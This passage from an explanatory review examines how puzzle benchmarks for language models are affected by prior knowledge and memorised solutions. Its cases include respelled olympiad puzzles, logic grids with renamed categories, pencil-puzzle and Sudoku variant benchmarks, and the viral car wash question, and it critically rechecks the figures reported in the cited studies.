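Khouja and colleagues also scored each model by its worst result on any version of each question. GPT-5's score fell to 29%, which they take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But a model that answers the same question inconsistently would score lower on this measure even if the spelling made no difference. Such inconsistency also complicated the results on reworded riddles.

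### Questions that nobody could solve

As a control, the researchers gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the questions without the clues, so the models could answer correctly only through luck or prior knowledge. After excluding easily guessed answers, such as single digits and yes or no, they found that GPT-4o got 7% right in the original spelling and 1% in the new spellings. When they first announced the benchmark, they reported almost the same figures for OpenAI's o1-preview, about 7% and below 1%.

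This is more direct evidence of prior knowledge than a lower score on solvable puzzles, which might only mean that the strange spelling made reasoning harder. These puzzles could not be solved by reasoning, and luck should help about equally in either spelling. GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" as *Aeth meddyg i Gymru* without any Welsh clues. The control cannot show whether GPT-4o knew Welsh or remembered UKLO's answer. It probably also understates the benefit of prior knowledge, because slight familiarity with a language could help a model use the clues without being enough to answer without them.

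Llama scored only 2% in the original spelling and 1% in the new spellings, so prior knowledge varies between models. Newer models seem to have considerably more of it. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, removed all the clues from 53 UKLO puzzles in their original spelling. GPT-5.4 still got 17% of the answers right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 15% and Gemini 3 Flash 27%. The study used a different selection of puzzles and had no respelled versions to show how much of each score was luck, so the increase over GPT-4o is only approximate.

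### Is strange spelling harder in itself?

Unfamiliar spelling could lower the score of even a model with no prior knowledge. The software that splits text into tokens tends to keep common sequences of letters together. A Turkish ending might be a single token in its normal spelling but several tokens in a new one, hiding the pattern the model needs to find.

Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model from Cohere. They either forced it to process foreign words one character at a time or put dashes between the letters.

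| How the foreign words were split | Original spelling | New spelling | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
| With dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| One character at a time | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

They conclude that tokens alone do not explain the drop, because splitting the words evenly did not raise the scores. But the even splitting cut the drop by at least half, mostly by lowering the scores on the original puzzles. Much of Aya's advantage in the original spelling apparently depended on familiar tokens. This is compatible with the model relying on prior knowledge, since it may recognise words only when they are split in the usual way. Aya solved so few puzzles that a difference of a point or two means little.

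Other research is divided on how much this matters. *UNVEILING* (2025) found that models solved more olympiad puzzles when the researchers marked the boundaries between the parts of words, so how a word is split can matter. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could work out the state of a game several steps ahead from its formal rules. Replacing the names in the rules with random strings lowered scores only slightly, and less than replacing them with unrelated dictionary words. Strange words therefore don't necessarily confuse a model, but a word in those games is only a label, whereas the parts of a word in a linguistics puzzle carry its meaning.

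To see how respelling affects people, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 graduates who spoke only English. Each person received one of six easy puzzles, in either the original or a new spelling. The average score was 21.7% in the original spelling and 16.0% in the new ones. The participants were unlikely to know any of the languages, so the drop of about 6 points is an estimate of how much unfamiliar spelling lowers scores when solvers have no prior knowledge. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the respelled puzzles. One thought the new versions were very slightly harder for a beginner, and the other saw no difference.

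The estimated drop is rough. After adjustment for which puzzle each person received, it was 5.8 points, with a 95% margin of about 6 points either way. Guessing alone would have earned about 9%, and only half the participants scored higher.

On the same six puzzles, reasoning models' scores also dropped by 5.8 points, while other models' scores dropped further. So the results show no clear sign that prior knowledge helped the reasoning models. That may be because models have little knowledge of the languages used, such as Warlpiri and Kabyle.

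Comparing languages gives better evidence about the role of prior knowledge. Scores fell by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 57 on the Italian one, while some new spellings of the Navajo puzzle raised scores. Among the harder puzzles, the drop tended to be larger for languages with more speakers. Unfamiliar spelling should add about the same difficulty in any language, but prior knowledge should help most with well-documented ones. Tokenization could explain part of this pattern, since standard tokenizers also work best on widely used languages.

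With *a* = 0.59 and *r* = 0.48, the formula from the first section gives *m*, the share of answers that came from prior knowledge, as 0.11 / 0.52, or about 0.21. If strange spelling accounts for 6 points of the drop, *r* should be 0.54 and *m* is only about 0.11. The margin of error in the human trial allows any value of *m* from zero to 0.21.

### New puzzles in real languages

Khouja and colleagues also obtained five puzzles from UKLO's 2025 competition before they appeared online. No model could have recalled their solutions.

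| Model | Original spelling | New spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% | 8% |

All four models still did worse in the new spelling, by an average of 6 points, which is about the same drop as for people. Recall of published solutions therefore cannot be the only cause. The remaining explanations are knowledge of the languages, the strange spelling and chance, but five puzzles are too few to show which is right.

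Chi, Malchev and colleagues (2024) relied on novelty alone in *MODELING*, a benchmark made up entirely of new olympiad-style puzzles, so that no existing model could have trained on them. They describe this as "no risk", which was true only for models that already existed. New puzzles about real languages also let a model use what it knows of those languages. Respelling guards against that and is easy to repeat, but newly written puzzles avoid both the strange spelling and the risk that a model will recognise an old solution. A tester who has the resources should do both, as in the small 2025 trial.

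### The zebra puzzle with everything renamed

Puzzles can also be disguised without changing their spelling. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) presents Mystery-Zebra, a benchmark based on two famous logic grids, the "Einstein" and "Zebra" puzzles. In each, clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee" determine how 25 items fit into a five-by-five grid, with one row for pets, another for drinks and so on. This clue means only that two items share a column, so replacing drinks with hobbies doesn't change its logic.

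The researchers made 19 new versions of each puzzle. One only rephrased the clues. The others either replaced between one and all five of the categories or kept the categories and changed the items, such as yellow to azure. The score was the share of the grid a model filled in correctly, and random placement would score 20%.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were nearly perfect on the original "Einstein" puzzle. Their scores fell as more categories changed, to close to 20% when all five had changed. Rephrasing did not cause the drop, at least for the "Zebra" puzzle, where most models did better on the rephrased version than on the original. Unfamiliar spelling did not cause it either, because the replacements were ordinary words.

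DeepSeek's R1 showed even clearer signs of recall. In the wrong answers that Beyer and Reed examined, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. The rows of a logic grid depend on one another, so reasoning from the clues would not make a model more accurate on the rows with familiar words.

Mystery-Zebra also includes 4,250 newly generated grids, which test whether the disguise itself makes puzzles harder. Openly available models did about as well on the disguised puzzles as on new ones of the same size, so the disguise seems to add little difficulty. But their scores on both were so low that a difference would be hard to detect. Llama 3.3 70B, the best model tested on the new grids, filled in only 34% of a five-by-five grid correctly. The benchmark's evidence about recall also comes from just two famous puzzles and from models that are now old.

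### Deleting a clue

Majmudar and Filatova removed clues instead of changing the spelling. They made two versions of each of their 53 UKLO puzzles, deleting a random clue from the first and the most important clue from the second. They ranked each clue by how many questions needed a word found only in that clue. In the Pali puzzle, for example, only one clue contains *hoti*, "is", and two questions need it. By this measure, 46 of the 53 puzzles had at least one essential clue.

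The models' instructions were to use only the clues and to answer "N/A" if these were not enough. Majmudar and Filatova report that, across the 106 damaged puzzles, deletions never led GPT-5.4 to answer "N/A", but led Gemini 3 Flash to do so twice and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do so 21 times. Average scores changed little, partly because a missing clue affects only some of a puzzle's questions. After the targeted deletions, Gemini's score fell from 73.0% to 66.2%, GPT-5.4's from 42.5% to 40.6% and Claude's from 31.3% to 29.3%. Only Gemini's drop was statistically significant. Human contestants averaged about 48% on the undamaged puzzles.

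The researchers also showed each model the original puzzle with its answers and asked whether those answers still held for the damaged version. For 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini judged a damaged version unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original.

That number overstates how often the model supplied missing information. The model scored zero both times on one of the 21 puzzles. On others, it may have answered the undamaged questions correctly and missed the damaged ones in both versions. Its score rose in seven cases, including from 70% to 90% on the Cherokee puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova find these cases especially hard to reconcile with reasoning from the clues. But losing a clue should not improve recall either, and the model attempted each version only once, so chance variation is a more likely cause.

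The perfect scores are more convincing. Gemini answered every question correctly in the Welsh, Swedish and Estonian puzzles after a targeted deletion that it had judged would make them unsolvable. It may have remembered UKLO's published answers, or it could have known the missing words, since all three languages are well documented. It might even have inferred them from related words in the remaining clues. Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to separate these explanations. Respelling the damaged puzzles would help to do so, because a model could still infer a missing word from the other clues but could no longer supply it from its knowledge of the language.

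## Pencil puzzles: questions published without their solutions

Olympiad organisers publish their answers, so testers have to disguise the puzzles. Fans of pencil puzzles, by contrast, usually post them online without solutions for others to solve. A model's training data may therefore include a puzzle but not its answer.

A pencil puzzle is a grid that the solver completes by following logical rules. Sudoku is the best-known kind. In slitherlink, the solver draws a single closed loop along the edges of the cells, and a number in a cell shows how many of its edges are part of the loop. In nurikabe, the solver shades some cells and leaves the others as separate regions. Each unshaded region contains exactly one number, which shows how many cells it has. The shaded cells must all connect through their sides and cannot fill a 2×2 square.

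### A nurikabe solved by hand

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | | |
| Centre | | | |
| Bottom | | 3 | |

The 1 is already a complete region, so the solver shades the two cells next to it, top middle and centre left. These two cells have to connect, either through the centre cell or by a path around the edge. The 3 blocks the edge path, so the solver shades the centre.

Two cells of the 2×2 square in the top right are shaded, so at least one of the others has to stay unshaded and join the region of the 3. That region needs two more cells and cannot pass through the centre, so it can reach the square only by taking the bottom right cell and then the centre right. The solver leaves those two cells unshaded and shades the top right and bottom left, which completes the puzzle.

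No step involved a guess, so this is the only solution. A grid with a 2 in the top left corner and another in the bottom right would have two mirror-image solutions, and puzzle setters would call it faulty. On a grid this small, anyone can confirm uniqueness by trying all 2⁷ = 128 ways of shading the seven empty cells. A 10×10 grid has up to about 10³⁰ possible shadings, so setters use a solver, a program that translates the rules into logical conditions and eliminates large groups of cases at once. A common check is to find one solution, add a condition that forbids it, and search again. If the second search finds nothing, the first solution is the only one.

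### 62,231 puzzles and a rule checker

Justin Waugh of the company Approximate Labs released *Pencil Puzzle Bench* in March 2026. Its database holds 62,231 puzzles of 94 kinds by 814 authors, all from puzz.link, a site that gathers puzzles from social media, personal blogs and competitions. Waugh ran a solver on each one to confirm that it had exactly one solution. For the test, he took 15 puzzles from each of the 20 most common kinds, five each with short, medium and long solutions.

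Marking pencil puzzles is much simpler than marking answers to Puzzling Stack Exchange questions, most of which a language model had to judge. The software behind puzz.link encodes the rules of each kind of puzzle, so it can check a finished grid without a reference answer. It can also check the board after every move and report any rule the move broke and where, for example that shaded cells form a 2×2 square.

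Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the post that announced the release, describes this as checking whether the reasoning stays valid. That is too strong, because the software checks the board and not the reasons for a move. It accepts a lucky guess, and it may not catch a wrong move immediately. In the small nurikabe above, shading the centre right cell straight after the centre would be wrong but would break no rule at that moment.

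### One attempt, many attempts and more effort

Waugh gave the 300 puzzles to 51 models. Each model had one attempt per puzzle and had to write out the whole solution as a list of moves. In a second test, most of the models could make moves, ask for a check and start again any number of times. This was expensive, so most of them tried only 30 puzzles of four kinds, while the top three tried 84 puzzles covering all 20 kinds. The scores usually quoted for the two tests come from different sets of puzzles. The middle column below gives the fair comparison.

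| Model | One attempt, 300 puzzles | One attempt, 84 puzzles | Repeated checking, same 84 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 27.0% | 20.2% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 27.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% |

The near tie in the first column is partly due to computing infrastructure failures. GPT-5.2 solved 81 puzzles and got 87 wrong. On the other 132, its request failed before it returned an answer, typically after two to three hours. (Waugh gives the failure rate as 35%, but 132 out of 300 is 44%.) Opus lost only 11 puzzles this way. The benchmark counts failed requests as misses. Without them, GPT-5.2 would score 48%, which is probably too generous because the puzzles that took longest were likely the hardest. Errors also ended 29 of GPT-5.2's 84 attempts with checking and 33 of Opus's.

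Repeated checking lets models succeed through persistence as well as deduction. The median attempt took 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221 turns over more than 14 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved one puzzle after restarting 62 times. Even so, GPT-5.2's gain on the same 84 puzzles is evidence that it did not recall their solutions, because a model that remembered them would have barely needed the checks.

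The comparison between effort settings is more useful still. GPT-5.2 can spend more or less time on intermediate steps before answering:

| Reasoning effort | One attempt, 300 puzzles | Repeated checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| Highest | 27.0% | 56.0% |

The last figure in the right-hand column comes from the 84 puzzles and the others from the 30, so the final jump is not a direct comparison. Waugh correctly calls the improvement in the middle column 81-fold, but this compares 81 solved puzzles with one, and a second solved puzzle in the baseline would have halved the ratio.

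As with Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the Sunday Puzzle, exposure cannot explain differences between settings of the same model. If GPT-5.2 had memorised many of the solutions, it should have been able to write out more than one of them without reasoning. The answer format weakens this argument a little, because models had to give their solutions as clicks at coordinates, such as "mouse,left,3,5". A model that remembered a picture of a solved grid would still have needed some reasoning to convert it into clicks.

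All these models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Waugh also ran each model once per puzzle and had no human scores for comparison.

### How much the custom protects

Waugh argues that the solutions should be missing from the training data because posting them is considered bad manners. Models may well have seen the puzzles themselves, since people share them as links that encode the whole grid. He considers this etiquette a stronger protection against contamination than an obscure source, because the community actively discourages people from publishing answers.

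The argument is plausible, and the results with reasoning switched off fit it. But the custom of leaving out solutions only makes them rare, so some may still be online. Waugh does not report searching the web for solved copies, as Balunovic and colleagues did for competition problems. The people who share puzzles on the site follow the custom, but some of the puzzles came from competitions, whose organisers often publish the answers afterwards.

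A larger weakness is that anyone with a puzzle's link and a solver can compute the solution, as Waugh did 62,231 times. A developer who wanted solved grids for training could do the same, or could have a program generate new puzzles of each kind. Withholding a pencil puzzle's solution only adds a little computing time, because the solution follows from the question, whereas a riddle's unpublished answer may exist only in its author's head. A model that can run code can also write its own solver during a test, so testers who want to measure deduction have to stop the model from running code.

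The release then ended whatever protection the custom had given. According to the documentation of *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, every record in the downloadable database, including those for the 300 test puzzles, contains a move-by-move solution. The moves are in the notation that models must use for their answers, so they need no conversion. The documentation also describes a ready-made environment for reinforcement learning. Its sample code loads the test set, so a developer who copied it would be training on the test. Approximate Labs' website shows step-by-step replays of models' attempts with checking, including successful ones.

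This does not affect the scores of the original 51 models, which were trained before the release. But for a model whose training data runs past March 2026, these are ordinary puzzles with published answers.

### What practice with the kind can do

A pencil puzzle with a secret solution still belongs to a familiar kind, as a generated knights and knaves puzzle does. Many websites give the rules of nurikabe and its standard techniques, including the one used in the worked example, looking for a 2×2 square that is about to fill up. An experiment by Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, shows how much practice with one kind of puzzle can help.

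The researchers trained a network on the released solutions. It has 7 million parameters, far fewer than a language model, and cannot read or write text. It keeps a draft of the whole grid and improves it by passing it repeatedly through the same two layers. The training set had fewer than 10,000 different puzzles of six kinds, on grids of at most 10×10. They excluded the benchmark's puzzles from this set and tested the network on 49 of them, from five of the six kinds.

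The network solved 62.6% of the puzzles in a single run. When the researchers added random noise, ran it 100 times per puzzle and took its most confident answer, it solved 91.2%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best language model with one attempt, solved 34.7% of the same puzzles. Seven leading language models together solved 55.1%, counting every puzzle that any of them ever got right.

The network cannot have recalled these solutions unless the database holds disguised copies of the test puzzles. It also did more than match patterns in a single pass, since a larger network that had the same training but answered in one pass solved only 2.0%. Yet it can do nothing except solve six kinds of puzzle. A high score on puzzles with unpublished solutions could therefore result from very narrow practice, and a language model could get such practice without its developer using the test set.

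Later attempts suggest that 91.2% is somewhat high. *Resample the Answer* (2026) rebuilt the method and reached about 80 to 82% on its held-out puzzles, compared with the 94.6% that Sghaier and colleagues had reported on theirs. A redesigned network in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) solved 72.2% of 61 benchmark puzzles at the end of its training, without the repeated noisy runs. One variant in that study solved 99% of the sudokus it trained on but 55% of new ones, so a model trained on solved grids can still largely memorise them. Counting *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026), at least four teams had trained on the database within nine months of its release.

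Sghaier and colleagues say they do not know whether the language models had similar practice, because the training data is secret. The sudoku scores suggest that any such practice had little effect. Sudoku is the most familiar kind of pencil puzzle, and the models have presumably read a great deal about it, yet in one attempt Opus solved none of the 15 sudokus and GPT-5.2 solved three, while the small network averaged 97.8%.

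Test makers can also keep the kind of puzzle secret. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch does not reveal which game, so that developers cannot easily prepare for it.

### Sudoku-Bench: new rules every time

Another response is to use puzzles with new rules. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 sudokus, most of them handmade variants. In one, the solver has to trace a rat's path through a maze of teleporters to a cupcake, and in another, the solver has to break the constraints shown in the grid. The set has 15 puzzles on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 and 70 on 9×9. Of the 9×9 puzzles, 20 are difficult sudokus with the ordinary rules.

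Many variants start with an empty grid, so the solver needs a first insight, known as a break-in, before placing any digit. The puzzle *Ascension* uses two common rules. The digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base, and equal digits may not be a chess knight's move apart. Together, these rules make five circled digits increase from one corner of the grid towards the other. The second circle in the chain is the sum of three different digits, so it is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Three larger digits follow it, so it is also at most 6, and the last four circles must be 6, 7, 8 and 9.

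An expert found this in about four and a half minutes, but none of the models the researchers tried did. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon resorted to guessing. The example matters for the argument about novelty because neither rule is unusual, but according to Seely and colleagues, no solver had seen the two interact in this way before.

The researchers conclude that memorisation is infeasible, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. Logic Masters Germany, a site for such puzzles, already had over 27,000 variants in May 2025, and some of these may well share a break-in. Still, training on ordinary solved grids would help a model much less here than on a benchmark with fixed kinds of puzzle. Familiarity with standard sudoku could even do harm. Some models responded that a puzzle lacked information, which the researchers link to the empty grids, since a standard sudoku always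 gives at least 17 digits. Models made a similar mistake on altered riddles, where they answered the version they knew.

In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort had the best score, 14.0%. It solved 11 of the 4×4 puzzles, one of the 6×6 and two of the 9×9, and no other model in the main results solved a 9×9 puzzle. The newsletter Generative AI Art later reported 33% for GPT-5 and called it the first AI to solve a 9×9 puzzle, but o3-mini had already solved two. In March 2026, another newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, ranked GPT-5 first on the 9×9 puzzles with 25.7%, or 18 of the 70. The two scores are consistent if GPT-5 also solved 15 of the 30 smaller puzzles. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so these results too are weak evidence about current models.

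### Solutions on video

Unlike puzz.link puzzles, Sudoku variants often have published solutions, at least on YouTube. The hosts of the channel *Cracking the Cryptic* solve one on camera nearly every day and explain each deduction aloud. They helped choose the puzzles for Sudoku-Bench, and those puzzles appear on their channel.

Sakana AI (2025), the company behind the benchmark, also released open data from more than 2,500 of the videos to help developers teach models to reason as people do. The data include about 10 million words of transcribed reasoning and roughly 2 million recorded actions, such as entering a digit.

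A finished grid would be hard to reconstruct from a transcript alone, because hosts tend to point at cells and say "this one", but the recorded actions supply the missing information. The transcript is enough to learn the break-in, which the hosts explain in full and which the benchmark is meant to test. A model that had learned a puzzle's key idea this way could work out the rest with routine deductions, and would seem to have had the insight itself. A model could also learn the break-in for *Ascension* from the benchmark's own paper, which explains it step by step.

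The rise from 14% to 33% could therefore come from better reasoning, exposure to the videos, or both. GPT-5 appeared after this data was first released in March 2025, but that does not show that its developer used the data. A tester could find out more by comparing puzzles that have a public video with puzzles of the same difficulty rating that have none, or by using variants that setters posted after a model's training cutoff. Setters keep publishing new puzzles, so supply would not be the problem it was with the Sunday Puzzle. The tester would need to run the models before anyone solved the puzzles on camera.

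## The car wash question: a new puzzle that became famous

A sudoku variant becomes a weaker test once somebody explains the solution on video. A question about washing a car also became a weaker test within weeks, because so many people shared it. In a post on the social network Mastodon on 15 February 2026, a user called Kévin described telling four chatbots, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away," and asking, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's chatbot all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

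*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. For a short time, the question was an excellent test because it was new, needed no specialist knowledge, and was easy to mark. A model that answered "walk" was probably applying the rule of thumb that you should walk when the distance is short, which works for most errands.

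### The first systematic test

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reported the first systematic test four days after the post, so the models had almost certainly not trained on the question. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason, with no further instructions. On the first attempt, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive".

Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 33 were wrong every time, and 15 gave mixed answers, including GPT-5, which was right seven times. The overall success rate hardly changed, from 21% on the first attempt to 20% over the next ten (106 right answers out of 530), although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse.

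Repeating the question showed that some of the first results were luck. Perplexity's Sonar passed on the first attempt and then failed all ten repeat runs. Its first answer was to drive, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. The later answers contained the same argument but concluded that the user should walk.

For comparison, the company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Wunderlich says this beats 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored higher in his own results, so the correct number is 46. The human score is also hard to interpret, because a person who clicks one of the two buttons without reading the question has a 50% chance of being right. If every careful reader chose "drive" and everyone else clicked at random, then 57% of the participants clicked at random. Alternatively,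 nearly everyone may have read the question and more than a quarter made the same mistake as the models. The article does not describe the participants or mention any attention check, so readers cannot tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

Wunderlich's employer, Opper, sells access to other developers' models, and his article recommends Opper's tools for reducing such errors. This is a reason for some caution about his conclusions, but Opper published the models' answers and reasons, so anyone can check the counts.

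### Changing the distance and the purpose

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested what the models' answers depend on. For seven open models, they measured how likely each model was to give "walk" or "drive" as its final answer and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

The model prefers walking when *s* is positive and driving when it is negative. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for both a trip to the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. A model that accounted for the need to bring the car would prefer to drive to the car wash at every distance. The table shows the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred to drive.

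| Model | To the car wash | To a coffee shop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 m | 500 m |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 km | 3 km |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 km | 5 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 km | Never |

The purpose of the trip mattered: every model switched to driving at a shorter distance when the destination was the car wash. This purpose lowered *s* by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model, and a drop of 2 divides the odds of "walk" by about seven. For six of the models, a short distance still outweighed this effect. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but the strength of its preference still varied with distance, and it only slightly favoured walking even for coffee 10 metres away. Li and colleagues conclude that it was right mainly because it had little tendency to favour walking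 for any trip.

This method forces a model to answer before it has written any reasoning, which can change the result. When Wunderlich let GPT-OSS-120B write an answer and a reason, the model was right in only one of ten attempts.

Polls by Opper also suggest that distance strongly influences the answers. When the car wash was 8,500 metres away, 44 of 46 responses in one version of Opper's *I want to wash my car* were "drive". Amazon's Nova Lite gave the right answer for a poor reason, that this was a long way to walk. Opper's *我要洗车,是开车去,还是走路去?* asked the question in Chinese without giving a distance. All seven models chose "drive", and GPT-5.4 explained that the car was the thing to be washed. Seven models are too few to show how much the missing distance helped.

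### When walking is the right answer

A model could also pass the car wash test by always answering "drive". To detect this, Li and colleagues paired questions in which a hidden requirement applies with questions in which it does not. Someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, can walk. The researchers' main score, selectivity, is

S = p₁ − p₀,

where p₁ is how often the model chooses the more cautious action, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p₀ is how often it does so when the requirement does not apply. A model that always says "drive" has p₁ = p₀ = 1 and scores zero, even though it gets the original question right every time.

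For their main test, they wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios that differed by only a few words. For instance, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes it possible to carry the item on foot. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer to each version.

In July 2026, researchers tested ten models on these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time when the requirement applied, but took the cautious action 18% of the time when it did not apply, which gave it a selectivity of 0.82. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best with 0.88, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, but this is somewhat inflated because their answers also determined which pairs the researchers kept.

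Marking these questions also requires care. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark a sample of the replies using notes that described the hidden requirement. They had removed that requirement from some of the questions, and GPT-5.4 rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to those. It made no errors when it marked replies using only the question and the correct answer.

### What a single question leaves out

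Sixteen of the 100 pairs require an object to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. The models' accuracy was lowest on these pairs, at 73% when the requirement applied, compared with at least 92% for each of the other types. Only 46% of their answers were "drive" when the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Four of the models had also taken Wunderlich's test, so readers can compare their results on the original with those on newly written questions of the same type.

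| Model | Original question, February 2026 | New questions of this type, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 out of 10 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 out of 10 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 out of 10 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 out of 10 | 69% |

Three of the four models did much better on the new questions. The formats differed, so the comparison is rough, but the original question was probably harder than most of its kind. People shared it because it fooled so many chatbots, so its results exaggerate how often these models overlook such requirements.

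Larger sets of questions can have the same bias. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions about impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The questions include many numbers, which can lead a model to start calculating. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the questions, and eight of the twelve models passed fewer than 30%.

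These scores are low partly because the researchers tested each draft on a strong model, kept the drafts it failed, and rewrote those it passed to hide the problem better. They acknowledge that the scores do not measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

Their more useful finding is that models sometimes notice the problem and continue anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the questions. Wu and colleagues looked further into such cases and found that the models often had the relevant knowledge and could state it once the distracting task was removed.

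*BrainBench* (2026), another response to the car wash question, uses 100 brainteasers to test for several kinds of commonsense error. Extended reasoning improved results only modestly overall and made them worse on some kinds of question. Humanity's First Exam, a later benchmark, also began from widely shared failures.

### The same model with different instructions

Jo wanted to find out why an interview-coaching product had answered "drive" to the car wash question when other systems answered "walk". Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question, with the distance changed to 100 metres, 20 times under each of six sets of instructions.

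| Instructions | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, with details about the user and the car | 30% |
| Adviser, with a four-step method | 85% |
| Adviser, with the method and the details | 95% |
| All of these, with further background | 100% |

The four-step method, which comes from advice for job interviews, requires an answer to cover the situation, the task, the action and the result. It includes no reminder that the car must be at the car wash. But in all 17 correct answers with the method alone, the model described the task as getting the car there, while in the three wrong answers it described the task as getting the person there.

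The version with personal details stated that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, yet the model still got the question wrong 70% of the time. Missing information about the car's location therefore cannot explain most of the errors, which weakens some people's objection that the question was unclear.

In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a short prompt containing the four-step method, the model answered correctly in all 100 attempts. When the same method was included in the coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model answered correctly in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

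Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply from a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. This explanation is plausible, but Jo did not test it by removing those instructions. The long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, a role that does not suit a question about a car wash. Jo never ran Sonnet 4.6 without the method, so it is unclear how much the method helped that model.

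Sonnet 4.5 could work out that the car had to be at the car wash, but did so only when something in the prompt led it to consider the goal. A score of 0% therefore shows that a model failed under particular conditions, not that it lacks the ability to solve the problem. Someone using the model with no special instructions still gets the wrong answer.

Success with a helpful prompt needs the same caution, because the prompt may just make a model favour driving. Jo did not include a question where walking was the right answer. The model's descriptions of the task suggest it was reasoning about the car, but they do not show whether it would have told someone buying a gift card from the car wash to walk.

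Li and colleagues checked for this with three prompts on four models, including one prompt that asked the model to break the goal into steps. Selectivity clearly improved in only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model, by 0.04. Some of these models had little room to improve on the questions where the requirement applied. Asking GPT-5.4 to start by listing the necessary conditions made it about 5 points more likely to apply a requirement that was not there.

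### The answer spreads

By the end of February, the question and its answer had appeared on Mastodon, Hacker News, Opper's website and the code-sharing site GitHub, and in Jo's first study. A Reddit discussion in April about a similar question drew more than 560 comments. Many of these pages explain why the answer is "drive". Chatbots began to describe the "Car Wash Test" when users asked about it. A model with web search could look up the answer during a test.

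Many models had clearly not learned the answer to the car wash question when Opper put the original version to them in two undated polls. In one, 37 of 50 responses were still "walk", and in the other, 28 of 44 were. The models differed between polls, so the scores do not show a trend. Both polls came after IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, in which the IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky said prematurely that the question had "been learned" and no longer worked because it was on Reddit.

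Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tested newer models through their public chat interfaces, using a version with a dirty car and a carwash 100 feet away. In May 2026, 30 of 51 answers were correct (59%), compared with 25 of 38 (66%) in March and April. He had added new models by May, so the drop does not mean that models were getting worse, but there was no sign of a sudden rise in accuracy after the question became famous.

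Reasoning often helped. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, when reasoning was switched off, but all except GPT-5.4 answered correctly when it was on. The identical wording suggests that the four failures were not independent. But reasoning did not help every model. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes, while a smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters passed in both of its modes.

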